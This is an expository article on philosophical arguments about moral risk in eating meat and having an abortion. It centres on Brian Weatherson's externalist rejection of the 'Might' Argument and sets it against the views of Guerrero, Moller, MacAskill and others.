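# Brian Weatherson on moral-risk arguments about meat-eating and abortion

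## Two arguments for caution: Guerrero on killing and Moller on abortion

Moral-risk arguments concern how to act when one is unsure what is right, and in recent philosophy they are usually about eating meat and having an abortion. Someone who studies the arguments on one of these questions carefully may conclude that the act is probably permissible. If she is honest, she will still allow some chance that she is mistaken, in which case the act may be gravely wrong, perhaps about as bad as killing an innocent person. Several philosophers hold that this chance counts against doing it. Brian Weatherson disagrees. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), he argues that a mere chance of wrongness is no reason to abstain, and he defends the wider view behind this claim in his book *Normative Externalism* (2019). He does not argue that meat-eating or abortion is permissible.

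Factual uncertainty is being unsure whether an act is wrong because one does not know what it will do. Weatherson's example is a driver who habitually runs red lights, knowing that people matter but not whether the car will hit one. Moral uncertainty is being unsure whether an act is wrong despite knowing the relevant facts. A hesitant carnivore knows that a steak dinner requires killing a cow but is unsure about the cow's moral status, the standing that makes it wrong to kill or harm a being without strong justification. Philosophers measure such doubts in credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1. Moral risk is the chance, given a person's moral uncertainty, that her act is wrong. Moral recklessness is the supposed wrong of taking such a risk without good enough reason.

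Weatherson denies that there is any such wrong. As a normative externalist, he thinks that the most important standards for judging acts and people do not depend on what those people believe, or have reason to believe, about the standards. Normative internalists think that what a person should do, or how others should judge her, depends importantly on her own moral beliefs or moral evidence. Bruce Russell (2020), in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*, calls the externalist position extreme, as Weatherson does. Russell grants that there is no merit in following whatever principles one happens to accept, but he finds it harder to believe this of principles that it is rational to accept.

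### Killing what may matter

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero came to the subject by asking whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen had argued that it excuses in the same way as ignorance of ordinary facts, so a person who acts from it is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance. To refute them, Guerrero needed a case in which someone is blameless for her moral ignorance but still to blame for acting from it.

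Guerrero argues that blameless ignorance is rarer than Rosen supposed, because the duty to investigate grows with the moral stakes. If Jack is checking an abandoned house for people because he is counting the town's residents, he need only knock and shout. Jill, who is about to demolish the house, may have to look in every room, perhaps twice. Rosen's chief example was an ancient Hittite lord who took slavery for granted. Guerrero replies that a man who beats and sells people has a heavy duty to ask whether doing so is permissible, and that the answer was not so hard to find. The lord is to blame for his ignorance, so his case cannot show that blameless ignorance excuses.

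The counterexample is Douglas, who is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner. He wonders whether the pig has significant enough moral status to make killing it for food wrong. If he knew that it did, he would spare it. He makes a reasonable effort to find out, which meets even the heightened duty, and he still does not know. He has plenty of other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible, but he likes the taste of pig, so he kills it and eats it. Guerrero stipulates that pigs do have this status, so Douglas acts from moral ignorance. His ignorance is blameless because the status of pigs is a hard question, unlike the wrongness of slavery. Guerrero still finds it natural to blame him.

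Douglas violates the principle that gives the paper its title. A person deserves blame, according to Guerrero, if she

- knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status,
- kills the organism or has it killed, and
- does not believe that "something of substantial moral significance" compels her to do so.

The first condition limits the principle to people who are aware of their own doubt. The principle doesn't cover someone who has never considered the question or is confidently mistaken about it, though she may be to blame for her ignorance. The condition about killing covers more than people like Douglas, who slaughters his own dinner. Guerrero says that using paper and wooden floors may be a way of having trees killed, and buying meat from a butcher would similarly seem to be a way of having animals killed.

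Guerrero prefers the everyday sense of believing oneself compelled, in which a person believes she is compelled to act when she thinks she has decisive moral reason to do so, all things considered. She may be mistaken, provided she gave it reasonable thought. Having to walk ten miles in the sun would not normally be reason enough, and neither is the taste of pork. Another reading treats the matter as a calculation. Suppose Douglas has a credence of 0.5 that pigs have significant moral status, and that killing a pig does 100 units of harm if it has that status and none if it doesn't. The expected harm is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so he would need a benefit of more than 50 units to go ahead. Guerrero sets this reading aside because people rarely have such numbers.

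Guerrero's argument is about blame. He does not say that killing the pig would be wrong whatever its status, and he explicitly allows that people can deserve blame for acts that turn out to harm nothing of moral importance. On his view, Douglas is to blame for taking the chance even if pigs lack significant moral status, much as someone who demolishes a building without checking inside is to blame even if the building was empty. This comparison treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, and Weatherson's main objection is to comparisons of this kind.

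Guerrero also thinks that several rival moral theories would support his principle. He imagines rational visitors from space to whom humans seem as pigs seem to humans. The visitors know they are uncertain whether humans have significant moral status. Humans would want the visitors not to kill them, and Guerrero thinks the visitors ought not to. The case supports his principle less clearly than it seems to, because humans do have significant moral status. A reader may condemn the visitors for killing beings who matter, without thinking their uncertainty is relevant.

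As worded, the principle is very strict. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that trees lack significant moral status does not know that they lack it, and knows that she does not, so she would be blameworthy for having trees killed to make her furniture. Guerrero's suggested repair, *Pretty Uncertain, Don't Kill*, applies only to people whose confidence is below some threshold, and he proposes 0.8. The revised principle no longer applies to her, but it also doesn't apply to a meat-eater who is 0.9 confident that pigs lack significant moral status, and a person who has read widely and decided in favour of meat may well be that confident.

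A threshold does not help someone who is deeply unsure about trees or bacteria, and Guerrero mostly accepts the consequence. He thinks that if she uses paper without a moral reason to, she is at fault for ignoring considerations she takes seriously, even if the rest of us find her doubts odd. Similarly, he thinks that someone who really does not know whether her driving will help cause a catastrophe for future people cannot excuse herself by saying that she hates the bus.

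### Why the verdicts on meat and abortion differ

Guerrero denies that a principle like this condemns most abortions. His argument uses a case modeled on Douglas's. A woman ten weeks pregnant has tried hard to decide whether the fetus has the moral status of an infant, but cannot. She would not have an abortion if she thought it did. The pregnancy came from voluntary sex, and the man will support whatever she decides. She would give the child up for adoption, she reasonably expects no lasting harm to her health, and she thinks six more months of pregnancy would be merely inconvenient. She does not believe that anything of substantial moral significance compels her to have an abortion. She has one, and the principle plausibly implies that she is to blame.

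Guerrero admits that some would call these circumstances contrived, and his defence depends on their being unusual. He argues that many women who have abortions either are not uncertain about the status of the fetus or reasonably believe they have a weighty moral reason to go ahead. The reason might be the effect of a child on the woman's life plans, the difficulty of raising it, the experience and health risks of pregnancy, or the stigma of having a child in her situation. He adds that such a belief is easier to hold reasonably because Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm have argued that abortion is sometimes permissible even if the fetus has the full status of a person. So the principle implies blame in only "a clear minority" of cases. By contrast, the only reason in favour of many instances of meat-eating is pleasure in the taste.

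Much here depends on reading "compulsion" in its everyday sense. On the arithmetical reading, a woman with a credence of 0.5 that the fetus has the status of a person would have to weigh half the badness of killing a person against her reasons, and few of the reasons just listed would outweigh it. Guerrero gives this as one ground for rejecting the arithmetic. His claim about a clear minority also depends on what women seeking abortions believe, and he cites no survey. His verdict on meat depends less on such assumptions, though it too applies only to people who are in real doubt and know it. Weatherson has conceded that a version of the argument about meat, recast as a warning against particular vices, may survive his objections.

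### How easily careful people go wrong

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Dan Moller (2011) focuses more on the reasons a person has while she is deciding than on blame. He addresses readers who have examined the arguments against abortion and concluded that they fail. He argues that these readers may well be mistaken, and that this possibility gives them a moral reason to avoid abortion.

Moller focuses on the Deprivation Argument, which he takes more or less from Don Marquis. Its premises are that killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that killing a fetus deprives it of a comparable future. Its conclusion is that killing a fetus is deeply wrong. An opponent can deny that the fetus has such a future. According to psychological theories of personal identity, a chain of memories, intentions and the like makes someone the same individual over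 time, and no such chain connects an early fetus with a later child. But according to a rival theory, animalism, people are human organisms, so the fetus probably is the later child at an earlier stage.

The opponent can also appeal to Thomson's case of the violinist, in which kidnappers force an innocent person to keep a dying stranger alive with her own body. Many people think that she may disconnect herself, and the opponent says the same of a pregnant woman. Moller compares this with a case in which a traveller in the middle of nowhere meets a stranger who will bleed to death unless he can use the traveller's valuable Persian carpet to stanch the wound. The traveller's life savings are in the carpet, but people overwhelmingly think that the traveller must give it up. This leaves open whether pregnancy is more like the violinist case or the carpet case, and whether such reactions are evidence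 about morality at all.

Moller thinks that nobody should be very confident about questions like these. His reason is that people often go wrong about them, as they do in complicated financial reasoning, and not merely that people disagree. A husband who bets everything on a stock after a subtle analysis of currencies and consumer demand may have no reason to change his mind about the stock, but he would be foolish to call the possibility of error negligible. Part of the doubt about abortion is metaphysical, since whether a fetus is the same being as a later child is not obviously a moral question. Moller intends his argument to cover metaphysical beliefs too, so the Deprivation Argument is not a pure case of moral uncertainty.

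Someone might still doubt that a person who knows all the facts could be badly wrong about the morality. Moller answers with the example of John Newton, the slave trader who wrote "Amazing Grace" and eventually became an abolitionist. Newton had seen the trade's cruelties firsthand, including rape, and he was already religious when he captained a slave ship. No new fact changed his mind. "Custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes", he wrote. The example shows that knowing the facts does not prevent moral error. But it is weaker evidence about the careful reader Moller has in mind, because that reader has studied the question and reached an answer, while Newton, by his own account, had been blind to it.

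### How much weight a moral risk has

A real chance of error might still make no difference to what anyone should do. Simon May, writing about politics, had called this sort of doubt "normatively inert", meaning that people have no reason to act differently until someone shows that their view is actually wrong. Moller replies with two invented characters, Frank and Sally, who each take a large moral risk to avoid a trivial inconvenience. He expects readers to find fault with them.

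Moller also argues from regret. Suppose a man has an affair because he thinks that only pleasure matters, but years later he comes to value loyalty and sees the affair as a moral mistake. Moller argues that his regret shows the risk was there all along, even if he could not see it and it would be unfair to blame him for missing it. Since people can foresee such changes, they have a reason now to take the possibility of moral error seriously, and not only to spare themselves painful feelings. This argument provides weaker support than the cases do. The man could regret the betrayal and still deny that the earlier chance of its being wrong was a reason in its own right. People also come to regret scruples, such as years of abstaining from something they now think harmless.

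Moller distinguishes three attitudes to moral risk. The first is that it never matters, so taking it is always permissible. He rejects this because it would let a person ignore a very significant chance of catastrophic wrongdoing even when avoiding it would require no sacrifice, and he cannot see how such a person could care about morality. Weatherson quotes Moller calling this view extreme, and adopts the view himself. The second attitude is that the slightest moral risk rules an act out. People would then have to ruin their lives to avoid a minute chance of a trivial wrong, and nothing would be permissible when both acting and refraining carried risk. The third, moderate attitude, which Moller defends, is that moral risk gives a reason against an act, but the strength of that reason depends on the circumstances and other considerations can outweigh it.

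He names five things that a person should take into account, and does not claim that the list is complete:

1. how likely it is that the act is wrong;
2. how wrong it would be, if it were wrong;
3. what it would cost her to refrain;
4. how far she is responsible for facing the choice;
5. whether refraining would also carry a moral risk.

Moller offers no formula for combining these factors and warns against reading them too precisely. Responsibility matters because a person whom someone else has forced into a hard choice can more easily justify refusing the burdens of caution. The possibility of risk on both sides limits the argument most. Euthanasia is morally risky, but so is letting an infant suffer horribly when it will soon die anyway. Moller therefore looks at the net risk, which is the risk in acting minus the risk in refraining. In disputes over euthanasia, capital punishment or the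 redistribution of income, he thinks the two roughly cancel out.

Eating meat is different because all the moral risk is on one side. Defenders of animal rights charge that it contributes to massive unjustified suffering, while no moral view seems to forbid abstaining. The only reasons to accept the risk are personal goods such as taste, and Moller concludes that people ought sometimes to give up some of those goods to reduce it.

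Moller argues that abortion usually has the same lopsidedness, because there is little reason to think it morally required. If it were required in general, giving birth would generally be wrong. He allows for exceptions, as when the child's life would not be worth living, or when another birth would cause others in the community to starve. He does not make an exception for a young woman when early motherhood would shatter her life. Her hardship is a cost to her, which may give her the option of an abortion but does not make continuing the pregnancy wrong. Moller remarks that a parent who ruins his life to give his child a small benefit may be crazy but is not immoral.

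Moller's conclusion is therefore limited. He holds that most people considering an abortion have a moral reason to avoid it, "probably not a weak one", but he does not try to say how often that reason should prevail. It applies even to some people whom Guerrero's repaired principle would not restrict. A woman who is 0.9 confident that the fetus lacks the relevant status is above Guerrero's threshold. Moller has no threshold, so she still has a reason to avoid abortion, though a weaker one than someone in greater doubt would have. If abortion is harder to justify, men also have more reason to avoid causing unintended pregnancies, and must accept greater burdens to do so.

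Moller is much more cautious about the law. A woman who continues a pregnancy to avoid a moral risk bears the burden herself, but a legislator who bans abortion imposes it on other people, which is deeply wrong if abortion is permissible. Legislators face a moral risk whichever way they vote, so the argument no longer has the one-sided risk it depends on. Weatherson agrees, and says the same of a ban on eating meat. He thinks that even if he is wrong about individuals, a wish to play it safe gives nobody a reason to support either ban.

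## Weatherson's three cases and the missing premise

Weatherson tests the idea of moral recklessness with three cases. In one, Carla is making a cake for a fundraiser and picks up an unlabelled bottle. She is fairly confident it holds sweetening syrup, but a week ago she was keeping arsenic in a similar bottle. She thinks she got rid of the arsenic but can't be sure. The bottle in fact contains syrup.

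Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and prefers the steak. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is not wrong, though she has the doubts that come with any philosophical conclusion. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She has also read the relevant literature and is pretty sure, but not certain, that a fetus at this stage does not matter enough morally to make abortion wrong. Weatherson stipulates that both women are right.

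This stipulation is part of the story, not a claim about the real world. Weatherson sets the cases in a world where the biological and medical facts are as they actually are and both acts are permissible, and he doesn't mind if no such world is possible. He says that a fully informed person in Martha's position would know that eating meat was permissible. He would prefer to say simply that Martha is right, but that would assume what is in dispute, since a normative internalist may think that what is permissible for Martha depends on her own beliefs or evidence.

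Each woman is also certain, correctly, that she has a permissible alternative. Carla can leave out the syrup, Martha can order the tofu, and Agnes can continue the pregnancy. Each would do so only to guard against a possibility she thinks unlikely. So if any of the three acts wrongly, it can only be because she is reckless.

Weatherson thinks Carla does something seriously wrong if she adds the syrup, even though the cake harms nobody. He thinks Martha does nothing wrong in eating the steak, and Agnes does nothing wrong in having the abortion. On his view, Martha may eat the steak because eating it is permissible, and her confidence is irrelevant. If eating meat were wrong, an equally confident and well-read Martha would be acting wrongly. This makes the verdict hard to apply in practice, since a real diner cannot stipulate that her opinion about meat is correct.

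### The "Might" Argument

Weatherson sets out the reasoning he opposes as an argument with a gap in it:

1. It might be wrong for Martha to eat the steak, or for Agnes to have the abortion.
2. It is definitely permissible for Martha to eat vegetables, and for Agnes to continue the pregnancy.
3. *Missing premise.*
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

He calls this the "Might" Argument and claims there is no good way to fill the gap. He compares it to Pascal's Wager, which tries to get people to believin God on the mere chance that God exists. Just as someone can reject the Wager and still believe in God, someone can reject the "Might" Argument and still hold that eating meat is wrong because of what it does to animals, or that abortion is wrong because of what it does to the fetus. Weatherson leaves direct arguments like these open.

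Weatherson accepts that Martha and Agnes can reasonably have doubts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book defending moral hedging, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that most people should have more doubts than they do, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about most things. They cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can score fundamental moral beliefs in the same way, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people who are overconfident almost everywhere else are probably overconfident in ethics too.

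It also matters whose doubts "might" refers to. Andrew Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, defends hedging but warns against equating the relevant probabilities with a person's own credences, because those credences may be unreasonable. On his reading, a dogmatic meat-eater does not escape the argument just by having no doubts.

The claim that there is a safe option is easier to challenge, at least for Agnes. In a footnote, Weatherson supposes that she wants an abortion because becoming a parent now would make her life significantly worse, and that people have a moral duty not to make their own lives worse without sufficient reason. Continuing the pregnancy could then be wrong. He doesn't find this persuasive, because it seems odd to call people who make heroic sacrifices immoral for neglecting their own welfare. But he has no strong argument for giving the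 view zero credence, and unless Agnes can rule it out completely, she can't be certain that continuing the pregnancy is permissible. He sets the point aside for most of the paper, but notes that even an internalist could use it to resist the argument. Sepielli also thinks abortion is a poor example, because there are plausible arguments that carrying a pregnancy to term is the riskier choice.

The alternative looks safe for Martha, but she would have to give up the steak she prefers. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner in a different position, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but takes seriously the view that it does. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, which in decision theory means that it dominates the foie gras. They think Jane would clearly be acting inappropriately,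 in some sense, if she chose the foie gras.

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, makes this point against the usual arguments about meat. If there is no moral reason against eating meat and a person would enjoy it, eating it is the better choice overall. Abstaining is therefore worse on one of the views she takes seriously, and the dominance argument "will almost never apply". Someone who wants Martha to order tofu has to weigh the possible wrong of eating meat against a likely loss of enjoyment, though this does not show that ordering tofu might be wrong.

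MacAskill accepts that people should take moral uncertainty into account, but he denies that doing so leads straight to conclusions about meat or abortion, partly because moral questions interact. He cites a 2016 estimate that giving about $3,200 to the right charity did as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A strict vegetarian diet would use up that sum over forty years if it cost only $1.53 a week more than the alternative. He grants that vegetarian food is often cheaper than meat, but a vegetarian diet cannot be cheaper than eating whatever costs least, which would probably include meat now and then. A person who hedges about animals should presumably also hedge about her duties to distant strangers, so a vegetarian diet may carry some moral risk too.

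His other reason is that there are several reasonable ways to compare the stakes of rival moral theories. There is no agreed way to compare how wrong meat-eating would be if animals matter greatly with what is at stake if they do not, and the result of the weighing can depend on which comparison is used.

### ProbWrong

The simplest principle that would complete the "Might" Argument is one Weatherson calls ProbWrong. Under this principle, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the only alternative is definitely permissible. He argues that nobody who accepts ProbWrong and knows her own state of mind can coherently be unsure whether eating meat is wrong.

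Suppose a woman is certain that ProbWrong is true and that she may eat vegetables, but her credence that she may eat meat is 0.9. She is also certain that she has these attitudes. Since her credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.1, it might be wrong, while eating vegetables is definitely permissible. ProbWrong therefore implies that eating meat is wrong for her. She can work this out, so she should be certain that eating meat is wrong, which contradicts her credence of 0.9 that it is permissible.

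Even if her credence that eating meat is permissible is 0.99, the remaining 0.01 leads to certainty that it is wrong. She can be coherent only if she is completely certain that eating meat is permissible, in which case ProbWrong does not apply, or completely certain that it is wrong. Weatherson finds this absurd, because these are hard questions and a person can coherently be unsure of the answers.

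The proof depends on "wrong" meaning the same thing each time, and many defenders of hedging think it doesn't. MacAskill and colleagues argue for two levels of "ought" with a case about a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would leave her with 50 units of welfare, half of what she would have if healthy. Giving it all to Charlotte would cure her, for 100 units. Splitting it would leave each of them with 49. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

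If it counts for nothing, splitting the drug produces 49 of a possible 50 units of value. If it counts fully, splitting produces 98 of a possible 100. So Susan knows that splitting is slightly wrong whichever view is true. It still seems to be what she ought to do, since giving the whole vial to either patient risks a much more serious wrong. Concluding this gives her no reason to revise her belief that splitting is slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues infer that one "ought" comes from the true moral theory and another takes account of her uncertainty about which theory is true. Sepielli draws a similar distinction between what a person objectively and subjectively should do.

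This distinction blocks the proof. The woman in Weatherson's example can be certain that eating meat is subjectively wrong for her while remaining 0.9 confident that it is objectively permissible. But the conclusion of the "Might" Argument is then only that Martha subjectively should not eat the steak, and an externalist will ask why that should matter much if eating it is in fact permissible. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people deserve moral criticism when they do what they think is very likely wrong even though they know of a safe alternative. This is plausible, but it does not apply to Martha, who thinks it very unlikely that eating steak is wrong.

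Sepielli agrees with Weatherson that no satisfactory premise can fill the gap, because the argument's existing premises only sort acts into wrong and permissible. To decide what Martha subjectively should do, we would also need to know how wrong the act might be and how strong the reasons for it are. A principle that left these out would treat a one-in-ten chance of breaking a trivial promise the same as a one-in-ten chance of murder. This objection doesn't rule out hedging, so someone can reject the "Might" Argument and still think that moral risk matters.

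### Irrationality and moral caution

Weatherson thinks ProbWrong fails because the word "wrong" appears in both its condition and its verdict. One repair is to change the verdict to "irrational". Ted Lockhart, whose book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) helped start the recent debate, defends something like the principle that it is irrational to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely not wrong. A woman can be certain that eating meat is irrational for her and still be unsure whether it is wrong, so the proof does not apply. Weatherson still doubts the result. The worry about Martha was that she might be doing something immoral, and it sounds odd to say that she is not immoral in any way but is irrational because of a moral risk.

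MacAskill and colleagues make the appeal to rationality more precise. They describe a morally conscientious person who tries to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. If Jane is like this, choosing the risotto is rational because it serves her preferences at least as well whichever view is true. But what is rational for Martha depends on how likely she thinks it is that eating steak is wrong, how much she cares about avoiding that wrong, and how much she wants the steak. On this account, caution can be rational in particular cases, but the account does not support a principle that *any* chance of wrongness makes an act irrational.

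Another repair is to require more doubt before ruling out an act. In *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, Matheson develops a principle he first proposed in 2016. It applies to someone who has considered whether an act is wrong and knows that refraining is not wrong. If she should, given her evidence and the like, either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgment about whether it is, then she morally should not do it. Matheson contrasts this with a principle like Lockhart's, which tells people always to choose the option more likely to be right. That principle would forbid an act that is 89% likely to be permissible if an alternative is 93% likely to be. Matheson's principle would not forbid it, because he thinks 89% is too high for suspending judgment.

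Matheson says that Weatherson's cases do not count against his principle, since it does not apply to someone who is justifiably almost certain. But he also argues that when the relevant experts are divided on a question, anyone who knows this should suspend judgment, even if she has studied the question and reached her own view. He thinks this often applies to meat-eating and abortion. Martha has read the philosophical literature, so she presumably knows how divided it is. If Matheson is right about disagreement, she should not be nearly sure, and his principle forbids her to eat the steak. Weatherson stipulates that Martha is right, but not that her confidence is justified, so the two philosophers do disagree about her.

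Matheson's main example does not settle the matter. Vlad is crushing old cars at a junkyard when a friend screams that her daughter has climbed into the next one, but another friend is quite sure that the girl is not inside. It would plainly be wrong for Vlad to crush the car before checking, even if it is empty. But Vlad is uncertain about a fact, where the girl is, and Weatherson already condemns Carla for taking that kind of risk. The example supports a principle about moral doubt only if moral doubt is comparable to factual doubt, and Weatherson rejects that comparison.

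A version of the incoherence proof also threatens this principle. Suppose a woman knows that she should suspend judgment about whether eating meat is a serious wrong, and knows that Matheson's principle is true. She can infer that she should not eat meat. If violating the principle is only a minor wrong, she can go on suspending judgment about whether eating meat is a serious one. But if violating it is a serious wrong, as it seems to be for Vlad, she can infer that eating meat is seriously wrong for her and has nothing left to suspend judgment about. Matheson could reply that she doubts whether the act is seriously wrong apart from her evidence, but this would again separate two questions about wrongness.

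Weatherson does not examine every candidate principle in this way. He says that would be like playing Whack-a-Mole, a comparison he borrows from Jerry Fodor, because another principle would pop up each time he refuted one, and he would never have shown that none could work. Instead, he tries to remove the motive for looking. He suspects that the intuitions behind principles like Lockhart's really favour ProbWrong, which he has refuted. This is too quick as it stands, because people often state a sound intuition badly at first. He gives more weight to a different argument, that people look for a principle because Martha and Carla resemble each other, and that the resemblance is misleading.

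### Guidance and the regress

Defenders of hedging object to externalism in general because telling someone to do what is right does not help her if she does not know what is right. They want a standard she can use. Weatherson replies that defenders of hedging disagree about how to hedge, and that an uncertain person may be unsure which of them to follow.

In his example, a woman has four options. Option A is in fact right, but she thinks it is horrible and rules it out. She divides her credence among three moral theories, X, Y and Z, which give the other options the values below. An act is wrong according to a theory if the theory gives it a negative value.

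| Option | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

The chance that B is permissible is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, since only theory Z condemns it. To find an option's expected value, she multiplies each of its values by her credence in the theory and adds the results. For D this is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −1. (The archived text of Weatherson's paper gives −2, but the ranking is the same.)

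She reads Lockhart, who advises her to do what is most probably permissible, which is B. Then she reads earlier work by Sepielli, who advises her to maximise expected moral value, which is D. Each ranks the other's choice last. As a compromise, she avoids any option that a plausible theory of hedging ranks worst, so she chooses C. Neither Lockhart nor Sepielli recommends C, and it isn't the right option either. She could look for a theory of how to choose between theories of hedging, but she might be unsure about that too.

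Weatherson concludes that every theorist has to impose some standard that a sincere person might reject. He would rather impose a standard about what is genuinely valuable than a technical rule for handling uncertainty. Russell describes a related dilemma in *Normative Externalism*. Internalists end up with a radical subjectivism if they insist on guidance that any person can accept, but their view becomes a form of externalism if they tell a person to follow the principles that her evidence actually supports, whatever she thinks it supports.

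MacAskill and colleagues answer that the regress has to stop. A person might have doubts at any given level, but it does not follow that she could have doubts at every level at once, and human minds are too limited for that. They sketch a layered rule under which someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should follow the correct theory of hedging. If she is also unsure which theory of hedging is correct, she should follow the correct theory for handling that uncertainty, and so on until she reaches a level where she has no doubts, perhaps because she has never considered it. If the compromise rule is correct at the third level and she does not question it, she should choose C.

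They admit that their layered rule binds even people who reject it and that no theory can avoid this, so to that extent they agree with Weatherson. But this does not show that moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what people should do because, as they point out, anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same difficulty. Carla might be unsure whether to maximise expected value or avoid the worst outcome, but Weatherson does not conclude that she can ignore the chance of arsenic. The regress is a good objection to anyone who demands a standard that every person can accept, but a weaker one to someone who thinks only that a moral theory should take people's doubts into account.

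### Who makes the "Might" Argument

Some people reason roughly this way about abortion, and MacAskill quotes two of them. Lockhart concludes that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases. Pope John Paul II wrote in 1995 that "the mere probability that a human person is involved" would be enough to justify an absolute ban on killing human embryos.

Guerrero's argument is narrower. It concerns Douglas, who kills a pig for dinner without knowing whether pigs have significant moral status. Martha, by contrast, is almost sure that eating steak is permissible. If her credence is above 0.8, Guerrero's repaired principle does not apply to her, and he can accept Weatherson's verdict about her. Guerrero and Weatherson may also agree in blaming Douglas, because pigs do have significant moral status in Guerrero's story and Weatherson does not think that moral ignorance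 excuses wrongdoing. They would disagree about a Douglas who had the same doubts in a world where pigs lacked that status, because only Guerrero would blame him for taking the chance.

Moller's claim is weaker than the conclusion of the "Might" Argument, as Weatherson acknowledges in a footnote. Moller holds that the chance that eating steak is wrong gives Martha a reason to order the tofu, but not necessarily a decisive one. So he can agree that the "Might" Argument fails, and even that Martha may eat the steak. To refute him, Weatherson has to show that the chance gives her no reason at all. He relies on the differences between her case and Carla's to show this.

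## Why a chance of wrongness is not like a chance of poison

Carla must not use the syrup, because it might be arsenic. Martha has a similar reason not to eat the steak if people should treat moral uncertainty much as they treat factual uncertainty, a view Sepielli calls "moral uncertaintism" in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. According to Russell, Weatherson considers the appeal to this symmetry the best argument for internalism. Weatherson admits that externalists treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and argues that they are right to.

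In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson argues against the comparison with poison mainly by offering a different one. He thinks Martha and Agnes are more like people who are unsure what makes their own lives go well than like Carla.

### Ricky, Bob and Bruce

Weatherson assumes that it is irrational to undermine your own welfare when nobody gains, or to put it at serious risk without a compensating gain. Ricky faces the same choice as Carla about the unlabelled bottle, except that he is baking the cake for himself. Using the syrup would be irrational, since he would be risking his life for a slightly better cake.

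Bob has a colleague who, inspired by the philosopher G. E. Moore, thinks that only personal love and the appreciation of beauty matter to welfare. Bob is fairly sure that this is wrong, but he respects his colleague and Moore too much to be certain. He has taught himself to judge paintings well and has learned what he can from them, but he doesn't enjoy them. On his way home he could stop at a gallery full of beautiful pictures with almost no trouble, but he walks past. Weatherson stipulates that Bob is right about welfare, which in the story consists of health, happiness and friendship.

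Bruce holds the same view of welfare, also correctly but without certainty. His doubts come from John Stuart Mill's idea that higher pleasures are worth more than lower ones. Bruce would enjoy the gallery, but he spends the night playing video games with friends instead, which he enjoys more and which helps keep the friendships strong. Like Martha, Bruce would have to give up something he prefers to hedge, whereas Bob would give up almost nothing. Weatherson thinks both men are rational to skip the gallery.

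A critic could use a version of the "Might" Argument against Bob. Appreciating beauty might be a large part of his welfare, so by walking past he might be doing himself serious harm, and he gains next to nothing by it. It is irrational to risk your welfare for nothing, so Bob is irrational. Weatherson replies that the rule against risking your welfare has two readings:

- Bob's welfare in fact consists in health, happiness and friendship, and it is irrational for him to risk *those things* for no gain.
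- It is irrational for Bob to risk his welfare for no gain, *whatever welfare turns out to be*.

Ricky breaks the rule on either reading. Bob does not risk his health, happiness or friendships by missing the gallery, so the critic can fault him only if the rule is about whatever welfare turns out to be. On that reading, Bob must protect anything that might, for all he knows, be part of his welfare. Weatherson finds this a much stronger and much less plausible demand.

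He adds an example for economists, who often equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. If someone offered you a pill that would make you want things that are sure to be true, such as the United States having more people than Monaco, you could rationally refuse it, even though taking it would satisfy more of your preferences. You should pursue the things you prefer, not the state of having satisfied preferences.

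A rule against moral risk has the same two readings. It may forbid endangering things that in fact matter morally, or it may forbid risking wrongdoing, whatever turns out to be wrong. Carla breaks the rule on the first reading because she endangers people, who do matter. In Martha's story, the cow does not matter enough to make eating steak wrong, so Martha breaks the rule only on the second reading.

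This argument depends on agreeing with Weatherson about Bob. As Sepielli notes in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, someone who believes in hedging about welfare will say that Bob should have gone in. Bob's near certainty that his colleague is wrong also matters. If he thought it as likely as not that a life without beauty was badly impoverished, a free visit to the gallery would look sensible, even if he expected to be bored. The case may therefore show only that a small doubt about welfare gives little reason to act, which a defender of hedging can accept.

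### Caring about rightness as such

Weatherson arranges his cases in a table. Normative uncertainty here means uncertainty about value, including what welfare is and what is morally wrong. A prudential risk is a risk to one's own interests.

| | Factual uncertainty | Normative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Prudential risk** | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| **Moral risk** | Carla | Agnes, Martha |

Defenders of hedging compare Martha and Agnes with Carla, who also faces a moral risk. Weatherson compares them with Bob and Bruce because of the motive each would need to play it safe. Bruce would not go to the gallery for pleasure, since he would enjoy the games more, or for education, since he has nothing more to learn there. He would go only because it might increase his welfare. For that he would have to care about welfare as such and not just about the things that make it up, and Weatherson finds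 this motive perverse.

He then asks why Martha would refuse the steak. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and by stipulation she does not need to. She would have to refuse out of concern for morality as such, which Weatherson thinks is also a bad motive.

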